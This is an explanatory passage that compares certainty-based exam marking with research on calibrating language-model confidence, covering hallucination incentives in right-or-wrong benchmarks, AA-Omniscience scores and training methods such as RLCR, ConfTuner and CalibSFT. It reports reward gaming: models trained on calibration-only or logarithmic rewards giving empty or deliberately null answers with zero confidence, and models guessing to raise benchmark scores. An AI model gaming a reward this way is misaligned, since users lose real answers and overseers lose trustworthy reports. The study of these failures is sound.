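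A pass mark can give students a reason to overstate their confidence. If a student needs three more marks and has one question left, she can pass only by choosing confidence level 3, even if she is guessing. Karlsson and Lunander raise this risk for weak students, though their own trial had no pass mark.

Students also worry about fairness. *The Reliability and Medical Students' Appreciation of Certainty-Based Marking* (Smrkolj, Bančov and Smrkolj, 2022) reports on 89 medical students in Ljubljana who took a voluntary revision test with the scheme. About half completed the questionnaires, and of these, 94% found the scheme useful and 78% found it fair. Their most common complaint was that someone who knows less can get a better grade, which is true. A student who gets eight out of ten right, all at level 3, earns 24 − 12 = 12 marks, while Ben earns 21 with seven right. Others feared that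 the scheme would penalize self-critical students or make graded exams more stressful.

Whether Ben deserves the higher mark depends on what the exam is for. A doctor who knows when to look up a dose may be safer than one who knows slightly more but never checks. If the mark is meant to certify only knowledge of chemistry, deducting points for poor self-judgment is harder to defend. UCL's adjustment is a compromise, since it ensures that nobody fails only for using the levels badly.

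Differences between men and women could also make the scheme unfair, but the evidence conflicts. In Karlsson and Lunander's trial in Örebro, women overestimated themselves more than men when they stated high confidence. Karlsson and Lunander note that this contradicts earlier research and that the women also tended to score lower. In Gardner-Medwin's early trial, men accounted for 14 of the 15 sessions with the clearest overconfidence.

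Teachers rarely use certainty-based marking, although the general idea is almost a century old. In Hendriks and colleagues' survey, 94% of students had no experience of it, and only one of the Ljubljana students knew it. There is little direct evidence on why, but the practical obstacles are clear. Students need time to learn the rules, and the Örebro students had the advantage of a statistics course. The scheme also suits only questions with a single clear answer, since a student who knows the material may lose six marks on an ambiguous one. On Moodle, administrators have to change a setting, or most grades may show up as 100%.

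### Language models in exam mode

Developers compare language models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, and most benchmarks mark answers as simply right or wrong. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a model that doesn't know someone's birthday. Guessing a date gives it a 1-in-365 chance of scoring a point, while saying "I don't know" scores nothing. Over thousands of questions, a model that guesses will score higher than one that admits ignorance.

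Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) developed this argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*. They compare models to students who guess on a hard exam, and conclude that models are "always in exam mode". They prove that under right-or-wrong marking, some answer always has a higher expected score than abstaining, because abstaining earns zero and, whatever a test-taker believes, at least one possible answer must have some chance of being right. Of the ten influential benchmarks they reviewed, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave very little.

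A student guesses because she wants a better grade, but a benchmark score affects a model mainly through its developers, who use such scores to choose training data, methods and the version to release. Habits that raise the score are therefore more likely to persist.

Right-or-wrong marking can hide a large difference in error rates. Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, was right on 20.6%, wrong on 76.8% and declined to answer the rest. GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0% and wrong on only 20.8%. Counting only right answers puts o4-mini ahead, but subtracting a point for each error would give it −56 points per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini −5.

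### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose an "open rubric", which means putting the marking rules in the question itself. Suppose a right answer earns one point, abstaining earns zero and a wrong answer costs L points. Answering is then worth p − L(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only when p exceeds the threshold

t = L/(1 + L)

A penalty of 1 for a wrong answer gives a confidence threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. With no penalty the threshold is zero, so the model should always guess. Negative marking on four-option questions fits the same formula. A penalty of one third gives a threshold of 25%, which is the success rate of a blind guess.

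Telling a model the marking rules lets it guess when errors are harmless and abstain when they are harmful. It can also change which model scores higher. When Kalai and colleagues told the two OpenAI models that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini stopped abstaining and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%, which shows that its lower score under the ordinary instructions had come from abstaining rather than from a lack of knowledge.

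They then tested whether open rubrics would give developers a reason to adopt a method that reduces errors. The method was a consistency check in which a model answers a question twice and abstains if it judges that its answers disagree. They tried it on four leading models of the time, using all 4,326 questions. The table gives average scores per question.

| Model | Right-or-wrong marking, rules unstated | Same, with check | Penalty of 1, stated in the question | Same, with check |
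|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Under right-or-wrong marking, the check lowered every model's score, so a developer who wanted to top the ranking would leave it out. With a stated penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the check raised every score. Kalai and colleagues report that it also helped with a stated penalty of zero, but abstaining would have been pointless there, so they had the model pick the better of its two answers instead.

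Models generally abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough. Without the consistency check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by answering nothing. At a penalty of 3, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure, but a negative score means that fewer than 75% of its answers were right, so the models overestimated their chances of being right.

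Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people who use these models rarely state how serious an error would be. Someone asking about a drug dose, for example, doesn't specify a penalty for a wrong answer. A model could therefore do well on tests that state their penalties and still be unable to judge how careful to be when none is stated. They suggest that benchmarks with unstated penalties could test this if the penalties suited the context, but it is hard to agree on how bad different errors are. Sorting responses into right, wrong and abstaining also fails to account for answers hedged with phrases such as "I would guess".

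The experiment shows that the marking rules can change which method scores best. It did not test whether new rules would lead developers to build more careful models, since it involved no model training or observation of developers.

### Where models stood in late 2026

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a factual test that penalizes errors and has been used to track leading models since November 2025. An automated system generated its 6,000 difficult questions from authoritative sources in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A right answer scores +1, a wrong answer −1, and an abstention or partly right answer 0, and the overall score ranges from −100 to 100. Models are told to answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong.

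At first, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that refused every question would have come fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 4.8. GPT-5 and Grok 4 answered more questions correctly, 39% against Claude's 36%, but their wrong answers pulled their scores below Claude's.

Scores have since risen sharply. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led an earlier leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the test, with a score of 33, and GPT-6 Astra led a later one with 44. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on this harder version with 67, according to the company's *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

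Most of that rise reflects greater knowledge. Fable 5.2 gets 79% of the questions right, so a net score of 67 means it gets about 12% wrong. On the remaining 9% or so, it abstains or gives a partly right answer. When it doesn't get the right answer, it still gives a wrong one more than half the time. For Claude 4.1 Opus, the same calculation gives just under half. A much higher net score is therefore not in itself evidence of better self-judgment. The comparison doesn't prove that the newer model is worse at recognizing its ignorance either, because the two models miss different sets of questions, and the few that the newer one still misses may be those where it has learned something false.

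By contrast, when Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon don't get the right answer, they give a wrong one only 4% of the time, though both have lower net scores than Fable 5.2. A low rate doesn't require much knowledge. The small model LFM3-1.7B has a rate of 8%, and a model that always abstained would have a rate of 0%.

The test is now also one of the nine evaluations in Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, a widely used overall ranking, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Developers therefore have some reason to care about errors as well as right answers. Kalai and colleagues wanted something close to this, although they would prefer to change the scoring of the main benchmarks themselves.

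A penalty of 1 is also mild, since a model gains on average by answering whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. If Fable 5.2 gave the same answers under a penalty of 3, its score would fall from 67 to about 43. Under a penalty of 9 it would be about −29, again worse than not answering at all. A model told of the higher penalty might abstain more often and avoid some of that loss, as the four older models did to a limited extent.

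## What happens when a model is trained to state its confidence?

Developers can also penalize overconfidence during training. In reinforcement learning for reasoning models, a program usually checks each final answer and awards one point if it is right and nothing if it is wrong. Training then makes any behavior that earned a point more likely, including a lucky guess.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, made the reward depend on confidence as well. Their model reasons about a question, writes an answer, discusses what might be wrong with it, and then states a confidence q between 0 and 1. It earns

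reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first term is the usual point for a right answer. The second subtracts the answer's Brier score. Damani and colleagues call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR).

### Why the true probability earns most

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model states a confidence of q = 0.6, a right answer scores 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 and a wrong one scores −0.6² = −0.36, so the average score is 0.6 × 0.84 − 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.36. If it states q = 1, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1, so the average is 0.20.

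For any chance p of being right, the average reward is

2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q equals p, so the model gets its highest average reward, p², by stating the true probability. Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If it states the true probability, an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, and one with a 20% chance earns 0.04. A deliberately wrong answer with q = 0 earns nothing. Certainty-based marking has the same property, since a student's best average mark rises with her chance of being right.

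This works only if a right answer earns enough points. If it earned half a point, the best average reward would be p² − p/2, which is negative whenever p is below 50%. A model with a 30% chance of being right would average −0.06 for its best attempt and 0 for deliberate nonsense. One point is the smallest bonus that keeps nonsense from scoring higher than the model's best attempt.

Even with a full point for a right answer, the reward gives the model little incentive to improve on hard questions. Raising the chance of a right answer from 10% to 20% adds 0.03 to the highest average reward the model can get, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. Under right-or-wrong scoring, each improvement adds 0.10.

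### When a wrong answer pays better

A logarithmic penalty can give the model a reason to answer wrongly. If the model states confidence q, a right answer scores ln(q) and a wrong one ln(1 − q), both of which are zero or negative. The rule is proper, meaning that the model gets its best expected score by stating its true confidence, so this problem arises only when the model can also choose the answer.

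Suppose the model's best answer has a 50% chance of being right, and a right answer still earns one extra point. If the model honestly states 50% confidence, its average reward is 0.5 × (1 + ln 0.5) + 0.5 × ln 0.5, or about −0.19. It would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of q = 0, which earns ln(1) = 0. At these weights, a deliberately wrong answer earns a higher average reward whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. A larger bonus for right answers lowers that threshold but never removes it, because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit.

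Damani and colleagues trained models on a guessing game in which each draw produced one of five options, with unknown probabilities. Each model saw up to five past draws and had to predict the next, but was told it could answer −1 with zero confidence if it was very unsure. The model trained with the logarithmic penalty chose −1 almost every time, so it was perfectly calibrated but never right. The model trained with the Brier penalty predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly, with an expected calibration error of 0.02.

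The same collapse did not occur on ordinary factual questions, where the logarithmic version reached 59.5% accuracy and the Brier version 62.1%. One possible reason is that giving a nonsense answer with zero confidence was an obvious option in the game, but a model answering factual questions may rarely try it. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that the model sometimes produces.

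### Accuracy, calibration and discrimination after training

For their main experiments, Damani and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters. They trained one version on 20,000 factual questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. In two-thirds of these questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, so that low confidence was appropriate for some questions. They trained another version on 15,000 mathematics problems. For comparison, they trained models on the same subjects, rewarding only correctness.

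| Training subject | Test questions | Reward | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | Same subject | No training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| | | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| | | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| | Six other sets | No training | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| | | Correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
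| | | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Same subject | No training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| | | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| | | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| | Five other sets | No training | 47.8% | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| | | Correctness only | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| | | RLCR | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.28 |

On the subject they were trained on, models trained with RLCR were about as accurate as models trained only for correctness, and much better calibrated. The model trained only for correctness on factual questions gave almost every answer a confidence above 90%, and its confidence was unrelated to whether the answer was right.

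Most of the gain on factual questions came from lowering confidence in general. The Brier score was 0.37 for the model trained only for correctness and 0.21 for RLCR. A model with 62.1% accuracy that wrote 62% beside every answer would score about 0.235. RLCR also made confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but an AUC of 0.69 is still far from perfect.

The benefit also depended on the model. With OLMo-2-7B, calibration error on the factual questions was 0.38 after training for correctness only and 0.09 after RLCR. With the newer Qwen3-8B, the drop was smaller, from 0.36 to 0.23.

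For the factual questions, the model was told to list specific ways its answer might be wrong, much as Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff told their participants to write a reason against their choice. To test how much this helped, Damani and colleagues gave the same instructions to the model trained only for correctness. Its calibration error fell slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip this step, its error rose from 0.03 to 0.09, and its responses became less than half as long. The reward therefore accounted for most of the improvement, though this step helped too.

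A model can be well calibrated on average and still contradict itself. Damani and colleagues sampled several responses to the same question and added up the model's confidence in each distinct answer. If only one answer can be right, the total should not exceed 100%. The total was close to 100% on HotpotQA but often above 100% on unfamiliar question sets, so the model was sometimes too sure of incompatible answers.

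Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained a model to list several candidate answers in one response, with a confidence for each. When only one answer can be right, part of the reward requires the confidences to add up to no more than 100%. In a test on medical diagnosis, the model used 510 tokens to give three diagnoses, while a single-answer RLCR model used 1,378 tokens for three separate responses. But the multi-answer model's first diagnosis was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model.

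### Three other ways to score confidence

*ConfTuner* takes less compute than RLCR and scores every number the model might have written, rather than only the one it wrote. When a model is about to state a percentage, it assigns a probability to each number from 0 to 100. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) multiply each probability by the squared error that the number would have produced, and add up the results. They call this sum the tokenized Brier score.

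Suppose the answer is wrong, and the model has an 80% chance of writing "90" and a 20% chance of writing "50". Its expected score is 0.8 × 0.9² + 0.2 × 0.5² = 0.70, and lower is better. Training makes the model more likely to write lower numbers after such answers. Over many questions, the model scores best by always writing the number closest to its true chance of being right.

ConfTuner needed only 2,000 questions with one response to each, and training took four minutes on four graphics processors. With Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.48 to 0.04 and raised AUC from 0.69 to 0.74. Both measures improved less with Qwen2.5 7B, whose calibration error fell from 0.63 to 0.42 and whose AUC rose from 0.69 to 0.72.

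Another method rewards only the model's confidence rating, not its answer. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) have the model write an answer, which they then treat as fixed. The model rates its confidence from 0 to 10, and they score the rating with a logarithmic rule, capped to prevent infinite penalties at 0 and 10. The rule gives the model no reason to answer wrongly here, because the reward cannot influence its choice of answer.

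On trivia questions, training Llama 3 8B to state its confidence reduced its calibration error from 0.35 to 0.02 and raised its AUC from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63%. Estimating confidence from how often repeated answers agree gave an AUC of 0.82, but that method needs several responses to each question, while the trained model only adds one number after its answer. Training took seven days on a single graphics processor.

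*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) extends RLCR by having the model state two numbers: its confidence q in its answer and its confidence r in the reasoning behind it. The reward is the RLCR reward minus 0.4(q − r)² if the answer is right, or minus 0.15r² if it is wrong. This is meant to make the model less sure of answers it reached by doubtful steps. But nothing in the training checks the steps themselves, so the model has no external standard for r.

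The extra penalties also mean that the model no longer maximizes its reward by stating its true probability. If it has a 60% chance of being right, its reward is highest when it states about 57% for the answer and 46% for the reasoning. This makes the model slightly underconfident, which may partly offset the overconfidence left after training.

Lee and Lee's control experiment suggests that a general drop in confidence explains part of the gain. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and then shuffled its confidence ratings among its answers. This kept the overall mix of ratings the same but removed any link between a rating and a particular answer.

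| Confidence ratings | Calibration error, mathematics | Calibration error, other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| RL-ARC, shuffled | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| RL-ARC | 0.18 | 0.16 |

In mathematics, RL-ARC kept most of its advantage over RLCR when its ratings were shuffled. In other subjects, most of the advantage depended on which answer got which rating, although AUC stayed at 0.54. Discrimination improved more clearly in the newer Qwen3-8B, where AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.83 in mathematics and from 0.66 to 0.69 in other subjects.

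RL-ARC also seemed to avoid RLCR's small loss of accuracy. With Qwen2.5-7B, it averaged 56.5% on the mathematics tests, compared with 54.8% for RLCR. But most of that gap came from one contest of 30 problems, of which RL-ARC solved four and RLCR two. The evidence is stronger for a Llama model, where the gap was nearly five points.

| Method | What it scores | Training | Main classroom ingredients |
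|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | The answer and the confidence stated with it | 15,000 or 20,000 questions, 32 responses to each | Incentive and practice |
| ConfTuner | Every confidence the model might have stated | 2,000 questions, one response to each | Calibration feedback |
| Rewarding Doubt | Confidence in a fixed answer | Seven days on one processor | Incentive and practice in judging finished answers |
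| RL-ARC | The answer, confidence in it, and confidence in the reasoning | 30,000 problems, eight responses to each | Incentive, practice and self-monitoring of the reasoning |

All four methods also need an answer key as an external standard. A student can study the key to find out why she was wrong, but these methods use it only to compute the score, so the model gets no worked solution to learn the subject from.

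Incentive and feedback are also harder to separate in a model than in a student. Miller and Geraci could offer students extra credit with very little feedback, but a model's reward serves as both, because training uses the score to change the model, whether or not the model has anything like a desire for points.

### When a model nearly always states the same confidence

Reinforcement learning can reward a confidence of 40% only if the model sometimes writes 40%. The model's "confidence prior", the mix of confidence ratings it gives before reinforcement learning starts, therefore limits what training can reward. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (September 2026) sampled ten responses per question from three open models. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a confidence below 50%, and most of the wrong answers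 also had high ratings.

They then trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR on mathematics. Its calibration error fell during training, but its AUC did not rise. The model still used only a few different ratings per question, and mostly shifted between high numbers until its average confidence was closer to its average accuracy.

Wang and colleagues explain this with a formula for how strongly training changes the model's tendency to write a particular number:

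change = chance of writing the number × (its average reward − the model's current average reward)

A better reward for honest confidence does little if the model rarely states its confidence honestly. Suppose the correct confidence is 40%, but the model writes 95% in 99% of its responses and 40% in the rest. Training then pushes the model toward 40% only about a twenty-fifth as strongly as it would if the model wrote the two numbers equally often.

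ConfTuner may face the same obstacle. It calculates the error for every number, so the model does not have to write 40% first. But it still adjusts each number by the same formula, which depends on how likely the model is to write that number. This could be one reason Qwen2.5 remained so overconfident, although Li and colleagues did not test that explanation.

After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder of two mathematics tests than on the easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. A student who predicts 90 before every exam similarly doesn't adjust for difficulty, and the predictions of Serra and DeMarree's students varied far less than their scores.

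The causes probably differ. The students' predictions seemed to follow the grades they wanted, while the model started with a habit from its earlier training. The student also has an advantage in correcting herself. If she predicts 90 and gets 70, she can see, without having tried it, that a prediction of 70 would have been right. In RLCR, the model gets a reward only for the number it wrote.

Wang and colleagues add a stage of supervised fine-tuning, called CalibSFT, before reinforcement learning to broaden the model's habits. The model answers each training question 50 times. The researchers then replace the confidence stated in each response with the average of the model's success rate on that question and the response's own score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If the model gets a question right 30 times out of 50, the right responses receive a confidence of (0.6 + 1)/2 = 80% and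 the wrong ones (0.6 + 0)/2 = 30%. The average confidence across all 50 responses is still 60%, the same as the success rate.

The researchers then select equal numbers of examples for each confidence value, because 61% of the original targets were exactly 0% or 100%. The model learns confidence from all the selected responses, but learns reasoning and answers only from the correct ones, so that it isn't trained to repeat its own mistakes.

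Training with CalibSFT first improved calibration and discrimination for all five reinforcement learning methods that Wang and colleagues tested. With RLCR, calibration error fell from 0.14 to 0.09 in mathematics and from 0.31 to 0.18 in other subjects. AUC, which measures discrimination, rose from 0.82 to 0.86 in mathematics and from 0.69 to 0.71 in other subjects. Accuracy rose by nearly two points in both. CalibSFT alone also reduced calibration error, but outside mathematics its AUC fell from 0.66 to 0.61.

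A narrow set of ratings therefore limits training but does not make it useless. AUC did not rise in the training run that Wang and colleagues examined, but on their mathematics tests RLCR without the extra stage reached an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.72 for the untrained model. The extra stage also takes a lot of computation, since it begins with about 1.8 million sampled responses, of which the final training set uses 34,900.

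A teacher could apply the same idea by choosing some topics on which a student usually scores 40% and others on which she usually scores 90%. The student would practice predicting the score her record supports on each topic. Just telling her to lower her predictions might replace a habit of writing 90 with a habit of writing 75. CalibSFT provides both a standard for the confidence rating and practice in using the whole scale.

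### Judging finished work separately

If a teacher graded an exam only on how well students predicted their scores, a student could hand in a blank paper, predict zero and get full marks. Damani and colleagues saw a model do the equivalent when they rewarded its entire response only for calibration. It soon gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero.

RLCR avoids this by also rewarding right answers. Rewarding Doubt avoids it by fixing the answer before the model states its confidence, as a teacher might collect exam papers before asking students to predict their scores. To compare the two approaches, Damani and colleagues took their model trained for correctness and applied a calibration reward only to its discussion and confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62.0%, and calibration error on the factual questions fell to 0.08, but AUC was only 0.53, while RLCR's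 was 0.69.

They suggest that learning to answer and learning to judge may reinforce each other. But the comparison is not decisive, because the model trained for correctness already gave nearly every answer very high confidence, the narrow starting point that Wang and colleagues describe, whereas RLCR started from a model without that training. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, Rewarding Doubt had about the same AUC as RLCR, 0.81 against 0.82 in mathematics and 0.70 against 0.69 elsewhere. Rewarding Doubt's calibration error was slightly higher in mathematics and clearly lower elsewhere. Separate rewards can therefore work about as well as a combined one, at least with some models.

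A developer can separate the tasks further by training a second model as the judge. Damani and colleagues trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to predict whether the first model's answers were right. In mathematics, the judge was better than RLCR at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.78 against 0.67. On subjects outside its mathematics training, it did worse than RLCR, with an AUC of 0.55 against 0.60. Using a separate judge also requires running two large models instead of one.

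A judge can even be another company's model. Li and colleagues used ConfTuner to train a small Llama model to rate answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Across five question sets, the Llama model's ratings had an average calibration error of 0.10 and an average AUC of 0.63, compared with 0.16 and 0.59 for GPT-4o's own ratings. The Llama model had no access to GPT-4o's internal activity, so it must have relied on what it could learn from the questions and answers. Better confidence ratings therefore do not by themselves show that a model has special knowledge of its own mind.

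Teachers have a related reason to keep a student's self-assessment out of her grade. If admitting a mistake could lower her grade, she has a reason to hide it, and if sounding confident could impress the teacher, she has a reason to exaggerate. Leaving the self-assessment ungraded removes both incentives, but may also remove her incentive to think carefully about it. A teacher could instead grade the work first, then give a small, separate credit for how closely the self-assessment matched the result. This is closer to Rewarding Doubt, which rewards accurate confidence without changing the reward for the answer.

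The same parameters produce both a model's answer and its confidence, so training one can change the other. When Bani-Harouni and colleagues tried their method on more models, accuracy fell from 66.6% to 65.0% in Llama 3.1 8B and rose from 66.9% to 68.3% in Gemma 2 9B.

The quality of the confidence ratings also depends on the program that checks the answers. For trivia questions, Bani-Harouni and colleagues counted an answer as right if its words overlapped enough with a reference answer. A model trained this way learns to predict whether its answer will pass that check. When the answer is a name or a date, passing is nearly the same as being right. For an essay or a medical report, they suggest using another language model as the checker. But if that checker tends to accept well-written wrong answers, training will reward the model for being confident in them.

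## Does the skill carry over to new subjects and new kinds of judgment?

After RLCR training on factual questions, a model's calibration error was 0.03 on new questions of the same kind and 0.21 on six other question sets. A student could run into the same limit. A term of chemistry quizzes with feedback might make her better at judging her chemistry answers, but no better at judging her history answers or at choosing which of two chemistry topics she needs to revise.

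### Is self-judgment one skill in people?

Psychologists usually study this question by giving the same people two different tasks. If self-judgment is a single skill, people who are good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones on one task should also be good at it on the other, even if their performance on the two tasks is unrelated. *Relating inter-individual differences in metacognitive performance on different perceptual tasks* (Song, Kanai and colleagues, 2011) found this pattern when people judged two unrelated features of visual images.

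The link between how well people judge their own performance on one task and on another is much weaker when the tasks are less alike. *Human Metacognition Across Domains* (Rouault, McWilliams and colleagues, 2018) combined 19 experiments. When both tasks involved perception, such as sight and hearing, how well people judged their performance on one correlated 0.55 with how well they judged it on the other. Between memory and perception tasks, the correlation was 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.21.

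Measurement noise may hide part of the connection. The measured correlation between two abilities equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. If two abilities correlate 0.5 but each test has a reliability of only 0.4, the measured correlation will be about 0.2. Mazancieux, Pereira and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a common conceptual space for metacognition in perception and memory*, note that measures of metacognitive efficiency, which adjust for performance on the task, have low reliability. Some of the older experiments also compared a yes-or-no task with a choice between two options, and people may form their confidence differently in the two formats.

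Larger experiments have since found more overlap. In one, 181 people did tasks involving recent memories, general knowledge, vision and executive function (the control of one's own thinking and actions). Metacognitive efficiency correlated significantly in five of the six pairs of tasks. But Mazancieux and colleagues warn that a statistical method common in this research can inflate these correlations. People who are confident on one task tend to be confident on the others, and this can affect measures of efficiency. In their review, they found no evidence that a single mechanism monitors every kind of thinking.

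Lund, Correa and colleagues (2025) report the result most relevant to schools in *Domain generality in metacognitive ability*. They tested vision, memory for recent events, and general knowledge of two topics, nutrition and the world economy. How well people judged their own answers on one kind of task accounted for up to 15 to 20% of the variation in how well they did so on another, a correlation of roughly 0.4. The lowest correlation was between the two general-knowledge topics, although Lund and colleagues had matched them for difficulty and format. They suggest that people may hold different beliefs about their ability in each topic. A student who thinks she knows more about nutrition than about the economy, for example, might judge her answers on the two topics differently.

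Age also affects some kinds of self-judgment differently than others. Meunier Duperray (2025) tested 443 adults aged 18 to 79. Older adults had lower metacognitive efficiency than younger ones for recently learned material but higher for general knowledge. *The structure of metacognition in middle childhood* (van Loon, Orth and Roebers, 2024) reports evidence that one common factor underlies children's different judgments about memory.

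Brain research suggests a mixture of shared and separate processes. Mazancieux and colleagues describe patients with damage to the front of the prefrontal cortex who were worse at judging their visual decisions but not their memories. Disrupting the precuneus with magnetic pulses affected judgments of memory but not of vision. But *Metacognition*, a review for educators, describes an analysis of 47 brain-imaging studies that found a network linked to confidence in both memory and decision tasks. The same analysis linked predictions and judgments made afterward to partly different regions.

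### Would practice in one course help in another?

A correlation between two abilities does not show that training one improves the other. People who run fast also tend to swim well because both require fitness, but a lesson that improves someone's swimming stroke won't make her run faster. A student might judge her own knowledge accurately in both chemistry and history because she works carefully, yet feedback on her chemistry predictions might not improve her judgment in history.

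The classroom studies by Miller and Geraci, Dewey and colleagues, and Foster and colleagues can't show whether the skill carries over to new subjects, because they compared students' predictions with their exam scores in the same course. The laboratory evidence is also weak. Carpenter and colleagues reported that training on a visual task improved confidence ratings on a memory task, but Rouy and colleagues dispute the gain. The benefit of Haddara and Rahnev's feedback did not extend even to a similar visual task.

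A school could test transfer by randomly choosing half the students in a chemistry course to receive calibration feedback and then asking the whole class to rate their confidence in their answers on a history test. It would have to measure calibration and discrimination separately, because a general change in confidence could easily be mistaken for a new skill.

Such a change seems the most likely to carry over. Mazancieux and colleagues report that people's general level of confidence is stable across perception, memory and general knowledge. Rouault and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people alternated between judging colors and symbols, and their confidence in one task affected their confidence in the other, regardless of how well they performed. A student who has learned to lower her chemistry predictions by 15 points might therefore do the same in history. This would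 help if she were also overconfident in history, but would make her predictions worse if they had been accurate.

### Training a model on how often its answers agree

Transfer is easier to test in a language model than in students, because researchers can train the model on one subject and immediately test it on another. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, did this with OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B.

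Steyvers and colleagues asked the model each training question ten times and counted how many answers matched the most common one. If six did, the question had a consistency score of 0.6. They then calculated how often the most common answer was right among all questions with the same score. This success rate, plus or minus a small random amount, became the confidence the model should state. For example, they mention that eight matching answers out of ten might correspond to a success rate of only 35% on difficult academic questions.

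Supervised fine-tuning then taught the model to give its own most common answer with this confidence. Unlike RLCR, the method doesn't reward right answers. If the model's most common answer was wrong, the training example contained that wrong answer. The model's accuracy therefore stayed about the same, which makes changes in its self-judgment easier to interpret.

The training questions came from three sets: MMLU-Pro (academic subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics) and TriviaQA (general knowledge). Steyvers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-mini on each set alone and tested it on new questions from the same set. They also trained it on all three together and tested it on questions about medicine, law and common misconceptions.

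| Test questions | Training questions | AUC before | AUC after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic subjects | Same set | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| School mathematics | Same set | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| General knowledge | Same set | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Medicine (MetaMedQA) | All three sets | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Law (LegalBench) | All three sets | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
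| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | All three sets | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

The mathematics result looks especially impressive partly because the test was unusually hard. Steyvers and colleagues had removed many questions on which all ten answers agreed, to give the model a range of consistency scores, and the model had to reply with just a number and a confidence. It got only 21% of the remaining questions right, so a calibration error of 0.75 means it must have stated about 96% confidence on average. Stating 21% confidence every time would have removed nearly all of that error, but the rise in AUC to 0.76 shows that the model also became much better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

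In medicine and law, both measures improved, but by less. On TruthfulQA, AUC rose but calibration got worse. Llama's calibration error there also rose, from 0.08 to 0.18. The difficulty of the training questions may explain this. GPT-4.1-mini had been right on less than half of the test questions from the three training subjects, but on about 80% of those in TruthfulQA, where each question has only two options. A model that has learned to expect many mistakes will probably underrate itself on an easier test, as would a student who learned to lower her predicted scores by 15 points in chemistry and did the same in a course where her predictions were already accurate.

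The two measures diverge more clearly when the model is trained on only one subject. After training on mathematics, GPT-4.1-mini's calibration error on general knowledge fell from 0.41 to 0.10, but its AUC also fell, from 0.75 to 0.71. The model had become less overconfident about general knowledge but no better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. Training on general knowledge lowered accuracy in mathematics from 21% to 6%, so a method meant to change only a model's confidence can also make its answers worse in another subject.

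### Rating one answer and comparing two questions

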